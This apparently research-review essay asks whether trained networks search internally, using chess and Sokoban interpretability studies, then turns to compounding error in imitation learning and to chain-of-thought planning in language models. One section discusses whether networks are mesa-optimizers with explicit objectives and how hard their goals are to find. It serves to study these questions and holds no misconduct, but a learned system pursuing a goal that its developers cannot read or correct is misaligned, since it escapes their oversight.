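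He still rejected the argument from compactness because he thought training favors small weights rather than short programs. He also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, developers should have been able to shrink the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he believed that performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half of all directions free would already make a solution a very large target, and that these directions needn't match individual parameters that developers could delete. Bushnaq also had unfinished mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions may be roughly the same thing.

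Whether such networks search internally remains an open question. Judging from the exchange, internal search is most likely in recurrent networks trained on varied problems with few regularities to exploit, and less likely in networks that make one pass through a fixed number of layers. Researchers have examined a network of each type, a recurrent one that plays Sokoban and a single-pass one that plays chess.

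### Telling search from a recognized pattern

The definition in johnswentworth's post covers a process's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between, so it arguably includes the program that switches off a panel of lamps by solving simultaneous equations. Oliver Sourbut objected to a similar case in the comments. He reserves the word "search" for processes that propose something and then evaluate the proposal, even if the first proposal is good enough. His usage fits the four-step argument better, because a system that never evaluates its candidates doesn't need an objective to rank them by. The post *Searching for Search* says that, beyond the familiar examples, "we don't even know what 'search' is".

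The main alternative to search is a recognized pattern that extends over several moves. In a *smothered mate*, a chess player moves the queen right next to the enemy king, a rook has to capture it, and a knight then gives checkmate because the king's own pieces block every escape. Experienced players know the whole sequence and can play it without comparing anything. So a network may represent future moves and still not search. Better signs of search are:

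- **Several candidates.** The network represents at least two possible courses of action before it commits to one.
- **Evaluation.** Its choice depends on where each of them leads.
- **Revision.** It drops a candidate after detecting a problem further along.
- **Gains from more computation.** It chooses better when it has more time with the same input.

None of these is conclusive alone. For example, a program that solves equations step by step also benefits from more time. Besides searching, a mesa-optimizer has to represent its objective explicitly.

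### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without the engine's tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. At every layer, the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers could therefore check whether the square where the follow-up move lands has an unusual influence on the *first* move. They used a method called activation patching:

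1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, where one small change makes the right move much less attractive to this network but hardly affects the weaker one.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the second run.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

Patching the follow-up square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering a probability from 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square naturally matter too. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle would have lowered 50% only to about 37% on average.

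The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the follow-up square to the square where the first move lands. In over a tenth of the puzzles, removing this single connection lowered the right move's chances by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Blocking information about what the piece could do after the follow-up move had at least that large an effect in 60% of the longer puzzles. A simple classifier could identify the follow-up move's landing square from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

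The network's choice in these puzzles therefore depends on a move two turns ahead. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. A stored pattern like the smothered mate could produce the same results. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so some of the mechanism may be specialized for sacrifices.

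Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for a second line of play in the network's computation. He used 609 positions in which the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it compared the two. He also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves.

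Other results fit pattern recognition better. A tree search depends on finding the opponent's best reply, but the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on different squares from the other moves. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found was especially important when the line ended in checkmate, while a different part of the network was more active in other positions. Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

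In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the network's preferred move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, because a classifier could find the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, versus 90% in puzzles the network solved. But 87.3% of them required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them.

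The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. A search that compared the two moves using these estimates would have picked the right one, so the network can't have been running such a search. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the tree search that generates Leela's training data, and it did much better, with its most visited move correct in 99.4% of the puzzles.

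The evidence from Leela supports look-ahead along one or two lines, which is less than the internal tree search that Hubinger and colleagues predicted. It comes from positions that researchers chose because the positions seemed to require look-ahead. The network also learned from the results of tree searches, so it may have learned some of those results as patterns.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

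The Sokoban network is a better test because it never trained on the output of a search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained it by *model-free* reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards without being given the rules or a way to simulate the game. The network is recurrent, running its three layers three times before each action and keeping its internal state for the next step. It solved 99% of new levels with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes.

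However, solving new levels was not in itself a sign of search. An ordinary image-processing network without recurrence solved 92%, and a deeper one solved 96%. Guez and colleagues also trained a small network whose memory they erased at every step, making it a reactive policy. It solved around 95% of the easy levels. They then used it to build a "medium" set, keeping only levels that it failed ten times in a row.

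The recurrent network solved about 5% more medium levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which let it process the same image for longer. A simpler recurrent network, which doesn't arrange its memory as a grid, did not improve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the same benefit on medium and hard levels with up to five extra steps.

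*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time helps most on levels with long solutions, probably because it keeps the network from getting a box permanently stuck. But the network's thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to examine, so if the network is searching, it apparently doesn't search the way A* does.

Bush and colleagues located plans in the network's activity and suggested that it builds them from both ends at once. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the level. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a certain direction. The network builds a plan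 like this:

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends the segments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers to continue straight and turns mainly when it can't.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
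4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path grids had stored from earlier steps. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 grids. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active after they removed the connections through which the directions suppress each other. When they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, the network could solve a level on a 40 by 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. Memorized routes would be unlikely to work on a grid that much larger, so the network has probably learned a general procedure.

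The evidence for each sign of search is as follows:

| Sign | Chess network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Several candidates | Cruz: two lines of play, in selected positions | Taufeeque and colleagues: two routes for the same box |
| Evaluation | Jenner and colleagues: the effects of a follow-up move influence the choice. Sandmann and colleagues: the choice can contradict the network's own estimates | Taufeeque and colleagues: obstacles weaken a route, and the stronger route wins |
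| Revision | Sandmann and colleagues: the preferred move changes between layers, sometimes from right to wrong | Taufeeque and colleagues: blocked paths shrink and others replace them |
| Gains from more computation | Not tested, since each move gets a single pass | Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues: more levels solved |

The Sokoban network shows all four signs, so it reasonably counts as searching, at least over pieces of routes. The result fits Vendrov's expectation that recurrent networks would be more likely to search. It doesn't show that the task *requires* search, because Guez and colleagues' memoryless network solved most of the easier levels. A hand-coded tree search guided by a small network still did better on the hardest levels, solving 94% of them in ten hours, while a nine-layer version of the recurrent network solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

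### Whether the networks have an explicit objective

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer. They argue that the numbers in the path grids work like values because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network follows the higher ones.

But these values don't reflect the length of a route, unlike the reward used in training, which includes a small penalty for every step. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the segments from the box and the target meet sooner on it. The researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer one. So its preference for short routes comes from how it builds plans, and no part of the network scores a finished route by its length.

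The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to work in a similar way. The network is retargetable only in a narrow sense. It can handle targets in new places because they appear in the image, but the weights that start paths at the targets also determine what kind of task it performs. Someone who wanted it to push the boxes against a wall instead couldn't simply give it a new goal, as they could give a route planner a new destination.

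Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how explicit the objective has to be. The path grids loosely meet the requirement because they rank competing moves, but the ranking is part of the planning process, not a separate standard for judging complete plans. The chess studies didn't find an explicit objective either. The chess network estimates the chance of winning, but the move it chooses can conflict with that estimate.

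This makes it harder for developers to find out what such a system is aiming for. If a network stored its goal in one place, they could read it and perhaps change it. In the Sokoban network, they would have to infer the goal from the weights that start, extend and erase paths. Researchers found those weights only after studying the network in detail, and it is a small network that plays a single game.

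## Do errors accumulate when an imitating policy acts for a long time?

A network will sometimes choose a wrong action, whether or not it searches internally, and a long task gives it many chances to do so. If the policy was trained by behavior cloning, one wrong action may lead to a state that the expert never visited. There, the policy is more likely to make another mistake and reach an even less familiar state. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

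Suppose a policy learns to steer a van from recordings of an instructor who always stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings contain no examples of getting back to the middle, so if the van drifts half a meter to the right, the policy has no correction to copy and may let it drift further. The policy's own mistakes produce these unfamiliar states, whereas in tests with new game levels or rearranged tables, researchers choose them.

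### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the average probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's in the states that the *expert* visits. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

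1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it visits the same states.
2. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with a probability of at most $e_t$, the policy's error rate at that step in the expert's states. These rates average $e$, so over $T$ steps they add up to $Te$.
3. After the first mistake, the policy may never get back on course. In the worst case it pays 1 at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total.
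4. The average extra cost is therefore at most $Te \times T = T^2e$.

If a mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most $Te$. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the $T^2e$ bound is 10 and the $Te$ bound is 0.1. With $T = 1{,}000$, they are 1,000 and 1. Since 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000 anyway, the $T^2e$ bound rules nothing out at that length.

Actual losses can come fairly close to the quadratic bound. A policy that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making its first mistake at each step, and never recovers from it, averages about 4.9 mistakes over 100 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a similar example by Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. If it always receives the correct previous item, as in training,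 it makes 0.1 mistakes per hundred items. If it relies on its own previous output, it makes 4.7 by their formula.

### Training on the learner's own states

The van's policy fails because nobody recorded how to return to the middle of the lane. Ross and colleagues collect the missing examples with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and a policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
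2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, and a program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The researchers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

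How much this helps depends on how much harm a single wrong action does. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a series of runs in which the learner hands control to the expert after no steps, after one step, after two, and so on up to $T$. Each run gives the learner one more action than the run before, and that action adds at most $u$ to the cost if it is wrong. Adding up the $T$ differences gives an extra cost of at most $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate in the states the *learner* visits.

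If the courier can always undo a wrong turn within three junctions, then $u = 3$, and the bound for $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ is 0.3. But if a wrong turn puts her on a ferry for the rest of the day, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is $T^2e$ again. DAgger can't prevent that, because even the expert has no way to recover.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of DAgger's policies comes within a constant of this bound. The $e$ in their guarantee is the error rate of the best available policy across all the states the rounds produced, so a policy of the chosen type must be able to imitate the expert in all of them. The expert's answers must also be reliable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with noisy feedback, a learner's behavior can differ from the expert's by more than the feedback indicates,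 and that this discrepancy can grow with the horizon.

In one of the original experiments, a policy steered a kart around a floating track in the racing game Super Tux Kart. With plain imitation, training on more of the human expert's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. DAgger added one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

The other game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of future actions. The learner chose actions without search, using four linear classifiers, one for each button, that received features of recent images and the last six actions. A policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings contained no example of getting unstuck. DAgger's policies learned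 to get unstuck, and the best one covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

### When the horizon doesn't matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which is common in training language models. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), they showed that a long horizon may do no harm with this loss.

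The logarithmic loss at one step is $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. It suits long tasks because the probabilities of the steps multiply, so the losses along a route add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy reproduces the whole route. If that total averages 0.05, the policy reproduces the expert's route at least 95% of the time, however many junctions the route has.

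This is compatible with $T^2e$ because $e$ usually changes when $T$ does. A hundred recorded routes contain 10,000 decisions if each passes 100 junctions, and 100,000 if each passes 1,000. If the same rule applies at every junction, the longer routes supply ten times as many examples of it, and the error per decision may fall to a tenth. Then $T^2e$ grows only in proportion to $T$, as does the highest possible cost, so the loss stays the same share of that cost.

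This reasoning holds only if some available policy can represent the expert's behavior. If none can, more data won't bring the error down to zero. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies that case and favors interactive learning over cloning, whose errors can again compound quadratically.

The result also depends on the actions being discrete, such as left and right, so that a policy can match them exactly. A steering angle can take any value, so a learned angle will almost never equal the expert's. If any difference counts as a mistake, the policy makes one at almost every step. For continuous actions, error accumulation depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow.

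### Continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues looked at systems that seem easy to imitate. The systems are *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. This holds both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Even so, the researchers constructed problems in which a learner can achieve a small error $\epsilon$ on the expert's data, but its error when acting is at least proportional to

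$$\min\{1.05^T \epsilon,\; c\}$$

where $c$ is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for a hundred steps and about 17,000 for two hundred. The theorem covers every policy that is smooth, has no memory, and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state. It makes no difference how the learner uses the demonstrations.

The cause is that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. A simplified example shows the problem. Let $x$ be the van's distance from the middle of the lane, and suppose each step adds the steering to whatever the van would do by itself:

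| | Next distance without steering | Expert's steering | Next distance with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road A | $0.5x$ | $-1.2x$ | $-0.7x$ |
| Road B | $-0.5x$ | $+1.2x$ | $0.7x$ |

The distance shrinks in all four cases. But if the learner copies road B's expert on road A, the next distance is $0.5x + 1.2x = 1.7x$, and a deviation of one millimeter grows to 41 meters in twenty steps. Recordings in which the van stays exactly in the middle don't reveal which road it is on. (In this example, the learner could simply leave the wheel alone. In the actual proof, doing nothing would imitate the expert badly on the recorded data.)

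A learner that knew how the system responds could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. If the system may be unstable without control, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in every case. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a sufficiently wide range of states.

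### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict several actions at once and carry out some or all of them before using a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows how chunking can stop errors from growing.

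Suppose the learner still mistakes road A for road B. It now predicts a whole chunk of steering from its present position, assuming that the van will respond as it would on road B. The planned corrections are $1.2x$, $0.84x$, $0.588x$ and so on, each 0.7 times the one before. A deviation of one millimeter then develops as follows:

| Actions per chunk | Deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 m |
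| 2 | 19 cm |
| 4 | 1.8 mm |
| 5 | 0.5 mm |
| 10 | 0.03 mm |

The steering within a chunk is still wrong, but it doesn't react to the deviation it causes, so the error can't compound. The van's stability also keeps reducing the deviation.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for stable systems in general. Once chunks are long enough, the policy's error when acting is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long it acts. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants. The robot also has to carry out the chunk, since predicting several actions and using only the first doesn't give the same protection.

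Chunking depends on the system being stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only commands a position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) reports that compliant, heavily damped controller settings give the tightest bound on failure, and stiff, lightly damped settings give the loosest. The settings with the lowest prediction error on held-out data may therefore not be the safest.

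For systems that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead:

1. In some of the demonstrations, add a little random noise to each action as the robot carries it out.
2. Record the action that the expert *intended*, not the noisy one.
3. Mix these recordings with undisturbed ones, and train a policy by ordinary cloning.

The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert gets back. Undisturbed recordings are also needed because noise can shift the average path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs would learn that shift. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require observing the learner act. In a simulated running task, it did about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly.

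Training on random walks may have helped the taxi network cope with detours in the same way.

The theoretical results differ because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Main assumptions | Growth of error with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Demonstrations only, with a fixed error rate per step | Up to $T^2$ |
| Ross and colleagues | The expert labels the learner's own states and can recover quickly | $T$ |
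| Foster, Block and Misra | Logarithmic loss, discrete actions, error measured over whole routes | None in some settings |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, smooth policy without memory | Exponential, up to a cap |
| Zhang and colleagues | Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks | None |

### Why chunking helps real robots

Compounding error explains only part of chunking's success in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These are some of their success rates in simulated tasks:

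| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic, Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic, Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Older observations lead to better actions because the robot has had less time to drift when it makes them, so they are more like those in training. For systems with smooth, predictable dynamics, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the error of a policy acting on the current state can grow as $2^T$. With chunks or delays of $k$ steps, it grows at most as $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$, these worst-case factors are about $10^{30}$ and $2.6 \times 10^{10}$.

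A second reason is that human experts pause. In one LIBERO task, the demonstrators pause when they reach a drawer handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so a policy that uses only the current observation has no record of how long it has waited. It waits for a random time and may then drift into unfamiliar states. This is a failure of memory, like the courier forgetting the bridge sign.

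On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay was clearly worse than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments, and combining these predictions is more reliable than depending on one. Varying the delay at random gave nearly the same success rates as chunking.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also finds that compounding errors only partly explain the benefit of chunks. The best number of actions to carry out at a time depended more on whether the expert's actions could be predicted from the present state alone. Compounding errors significantly affected this number only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations.

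Long tasks can also cause problems during training. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that policies trained on more distant goals became worse at reaching nearby ones. The paper detected this by using a perfect planner to break long tasks into short ones, so that the policy never had to aim far ahead. Performance fell sharply for cloned policies and less for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Accumulated mistakes may therefore not be the main reason a cloned policy fails at a long task.

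### The chance of a flawless run

A common shortcut for estimating reliability is the formula $(1-e)^T$, which gives the chance of completing $T$ steps without a mistake if each step independently goes wrong with probability $e$. For $e = 0.001$, the chance is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a policy gets every step wrong on one route in a hundred and makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is 1% and it completes 99% of its routes, but the formula predicts 37% for routes of 100 steps. The formula can also greatly overestimate success. Farebrother and colleagues' cloned policy moved one cube 90% of the time, so the formula predicts 66% for four cubes, but the policy never moved all four.

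The formula also equals the success rate only if every mistake is fatal. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. But if the policy corrects 99% of its mistakes before they do any harm, only one step in 10,000 causes a failure, and the policy completes about 90% of 1,000-step tasks. Corrections can also come from outside the policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect inconsistent behavior or a lack of progress and warn of an approaching failure.

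Language models have a similar problem, because whatever a model writes becomes part of its input. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. If $e$ is the error rate on an error-free history, this effect doesn't change the chance of a flawless run. But it makes a second mistake more likely than the first, which makes recovery harder. The effect may occur because error-filled text is unfamiliar to the model, or because the model has learned that such text usually continues with more errors.

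A training method can address the accumulation of errors by using the model's own output, as DAgger does. *Projected Distillation* (2026) analyzes training on corrected versions of a model's answers. The bound on the error from drift grows in proportion to the answer's length if each correction changes only a few words, but with the square of the length if each correction rewrites the whole answer.

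Errors can also be caught while the model is acting. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had language models complete 1,048,575 moves of the Towers of Hanoi, the full solution for twenty disks, by voting on each small step. To have an even chance of doing this without any mistakes or corrections, a model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million. Voting allows a much higher rate. Suppose each vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and a simple majority decides (an illustration, not their exact procedure):

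| Votes per move | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance of a flawless million-move run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 70% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |

The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, provided the copies of the model don't share errors. If every copy chose the same wrong move in one position out of 10,000, the run would contain about a hundred mistakes that voting could not remove.

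Voting counts how many copies agree on a move without evaluating where the move leads, so it isn't search. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can carry out an extremely long sequence without search. But it is weak evidence about new problems, because a short rule gives the right move from every position in the puzzle.

### Reactive policies and planners

Compounding error comes from imitation without correction, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer search to reactive policies. DAgger and noisy demonstrations reduce it, and both can still produce an ordinary reactive policy. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the learner trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. OpenAI Five learned to play long games of Dota this way.

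Errors also compound in planners, as Millidge pointed out, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a planner's model predicts 99.9% of single steps correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a 1,000-step forecast right only 37% of the time. Replanning from the real state after every action limits this accumulation, but a reactive policy also starts from the real state at every step.

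Search has an advantage when the planner's model remains accurate in states the policy wasn't trained on. A courier with a good map can find her way back from a street that no instructor ever drove down, while a cloned policy may have learned nothing that helps there. DAgger removes this advantage only for the kinds of states that come up during its training rounds. If a new task leads to states that neither the expert nor the learner has visited, the policy's success again depends on how well it generalizes, even if it has learned to recover from all its usual mistakes.

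## What do language models show about long, unfamiliar problems?

Language models now attempt a wider range of new tasks than any robot or game program, but it is hard to say whether they are reactive policies or searchers. A language model chooses each *token* (a word or piece of a word) by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. The computation in each layer grows with the length of the text. If every token counts as an action, the model is a reactive policy whose input includes everything it has already written.

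The answer changes if an action is something the model does outside its own text, such as a move in a puzzle. Before the move, the model can write thousands of tokens of working, known as a *chain of thought*. This text serves as memory, and the model can use it to propose a move, check where it leads and drop it for another. Similarly, a courier who could only glance at a page and add one word at a time would be reactive at every glance, but after an hour the page might list three routes with their driving times and a tick beside the fastest.

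A chain of thought is therefore run-time computation that can grow with the difficulty of the case. The theorems about small, fast policies support using this kind of computation. A chain of thought may also be search, depending on what the model writes.

### What written steps make possible

Suppose someone shuffles five cups $n$ times, describes each shuffle in a list, and asks for the final order of the cups. This is easy with a pencil, because one can write down the new order after each shuffle. Without notes, it is much harder than working out which way a courier is facing after a list of left and right turns, because the order of the shuffles matters. The courier's direction depends only on the total number of turns each way, so different parts of the list can be counted in parallel.

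Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from written steps. Their results depend on how the number of steps grows with the length $n$ of the input:

| Written steps | Steps for $n = 1{,}000$ | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only what circuits of fixed depth can do, which excludes the cups |
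| About $\log n$ | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| About $n^2$ | 1 million | Find out whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Depends on the polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |

The limits in the first two rows depend on standard assumptions of complexity theory. The other rows describe what a slightly idealized transformer can do with suitable weights, but the proofs don't show that training would find those weights.

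Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem still applies to a model that writes a polynomial number of steps before each action. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, such a model could solve every case of their formula problem only if its chain of thought grew faster than any polynomial.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a trained model loses its written steps. The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on problems like the one with the cups, using the sixty rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps. Models that wrote down the running result after each shuffle solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these notes just before the answer, accuracy fell to one in sixty, the same as guessing. Models trained without notes managed short lists, and those with more layers managed somewhat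 longer ones, but all of them failed once the lists grew long enough. Writing fewer steps than there were shuffles wasn't enough either.

They also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy. A finished chain usually contains the answer, and a single pass can find it among shuffled sentences, so this result doesn't show that the model could have written the sentences in any order.

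The four-step argument treats the need for more run-time computation as a need for search, but the cup task requires only the former. The computation it requires grows with its length, so a policy with a fixed number of layers fails on long lists, as premise 3 predicts. But the notes only record what has happened so far, without comparing possible futures, so the conclusion about search doesn't follow.

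### Recipes that depend on other recipes

Commercial language models train on so much text that outsiders can't easily tell whether a task is new to a model. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on an invented world of recipes. Combining certain materials produces a new item, which may be an ingredient for another recipe. The model starts with a set of materials, some useless, and has to make a target item within 20 steps. Every test used new combinations of familiar items.

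One group of models learned to name the next action directly. The other learned to reason about the recipes first. In one example, the target is a Star Elixir:

1. A Star Elixir needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. The model has neither.
2. A Ruby Matrix needs Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution. The model has neither.
3. Nymph Gel needs a Mithril Nugget and Sylph Thread. The model has both, so it combines them.

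The researchers gave each model 1,440 tasks and eight attempts at each. On tasks of one to five steps, direct answers succeeded in 89.5% of attempts and written reasoning in 98.9%. Written reasoning led by 39.3 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps and by 45.8 points on longer tasks. However, direct answering used fewer tokens, and the models learned their training tasks faster with it.

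Men and colleagues describe the written reasoning as depth-first search, because a recipe can have alternatives and the model could in principle explore them. But in the example, the model doesn't compare any alternatives. It works backward from the goal to the first ingredient it can make, as an agent clears the blocks on top of B before it moves B. So the example is clearer evidence for the value of writing down subgoals than for the value of search.

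A second experiment varied the lengths of the training tasks. The table gives the share of test tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Training data | 1–5 steps | 6–8 steps | 9 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short tasks and 5% of the middle-length data | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| Short and middle-length tasks and 5% of the long data | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
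| Short and middle-length tasks and 50% of the long data | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

The first row counts against recombination, because models that had learned the individual recipes almost never managed a task just one to three steps longer than those they had trained on. The second row makes it less likely that they lacked the component skills. A small number of longer examples raised success from 0.8% to 51.9%, perhaps because models trained only on short tasks had learned that a task is over by the fifth step. The effect was much weaker for long tasks, where 5% of the data raised success to only 11.5%.

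Bad training examples reduced success far more on long tasks than on short ones, again because errors accumulate. When half of the patterns in the training data were poor, such as picking materials without any reasoning, the model still succeeded in 68% of attempts at short tasks but in less than 1% of attempts at long ones.

### Planning problems with disguised names

The recipe models are tiny, whereas Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested commercial models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They used 360 newly generated planning tasks and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. Each model received a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state and the goal, and had to write a complete plan in one attempt, without tools. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave three conventional planners, which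 search explicitly, up to 30 minutes per task. These included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

The researchers also prepared a disguised version of each task, in which random strings replaced the names of all objects, facts and actions. A planner isn't affected by this, but a language model can no longer use what it knows about trucks or elevators. The table shows the number of tasks solved, out of 45 per domain:

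| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Running an elevator | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
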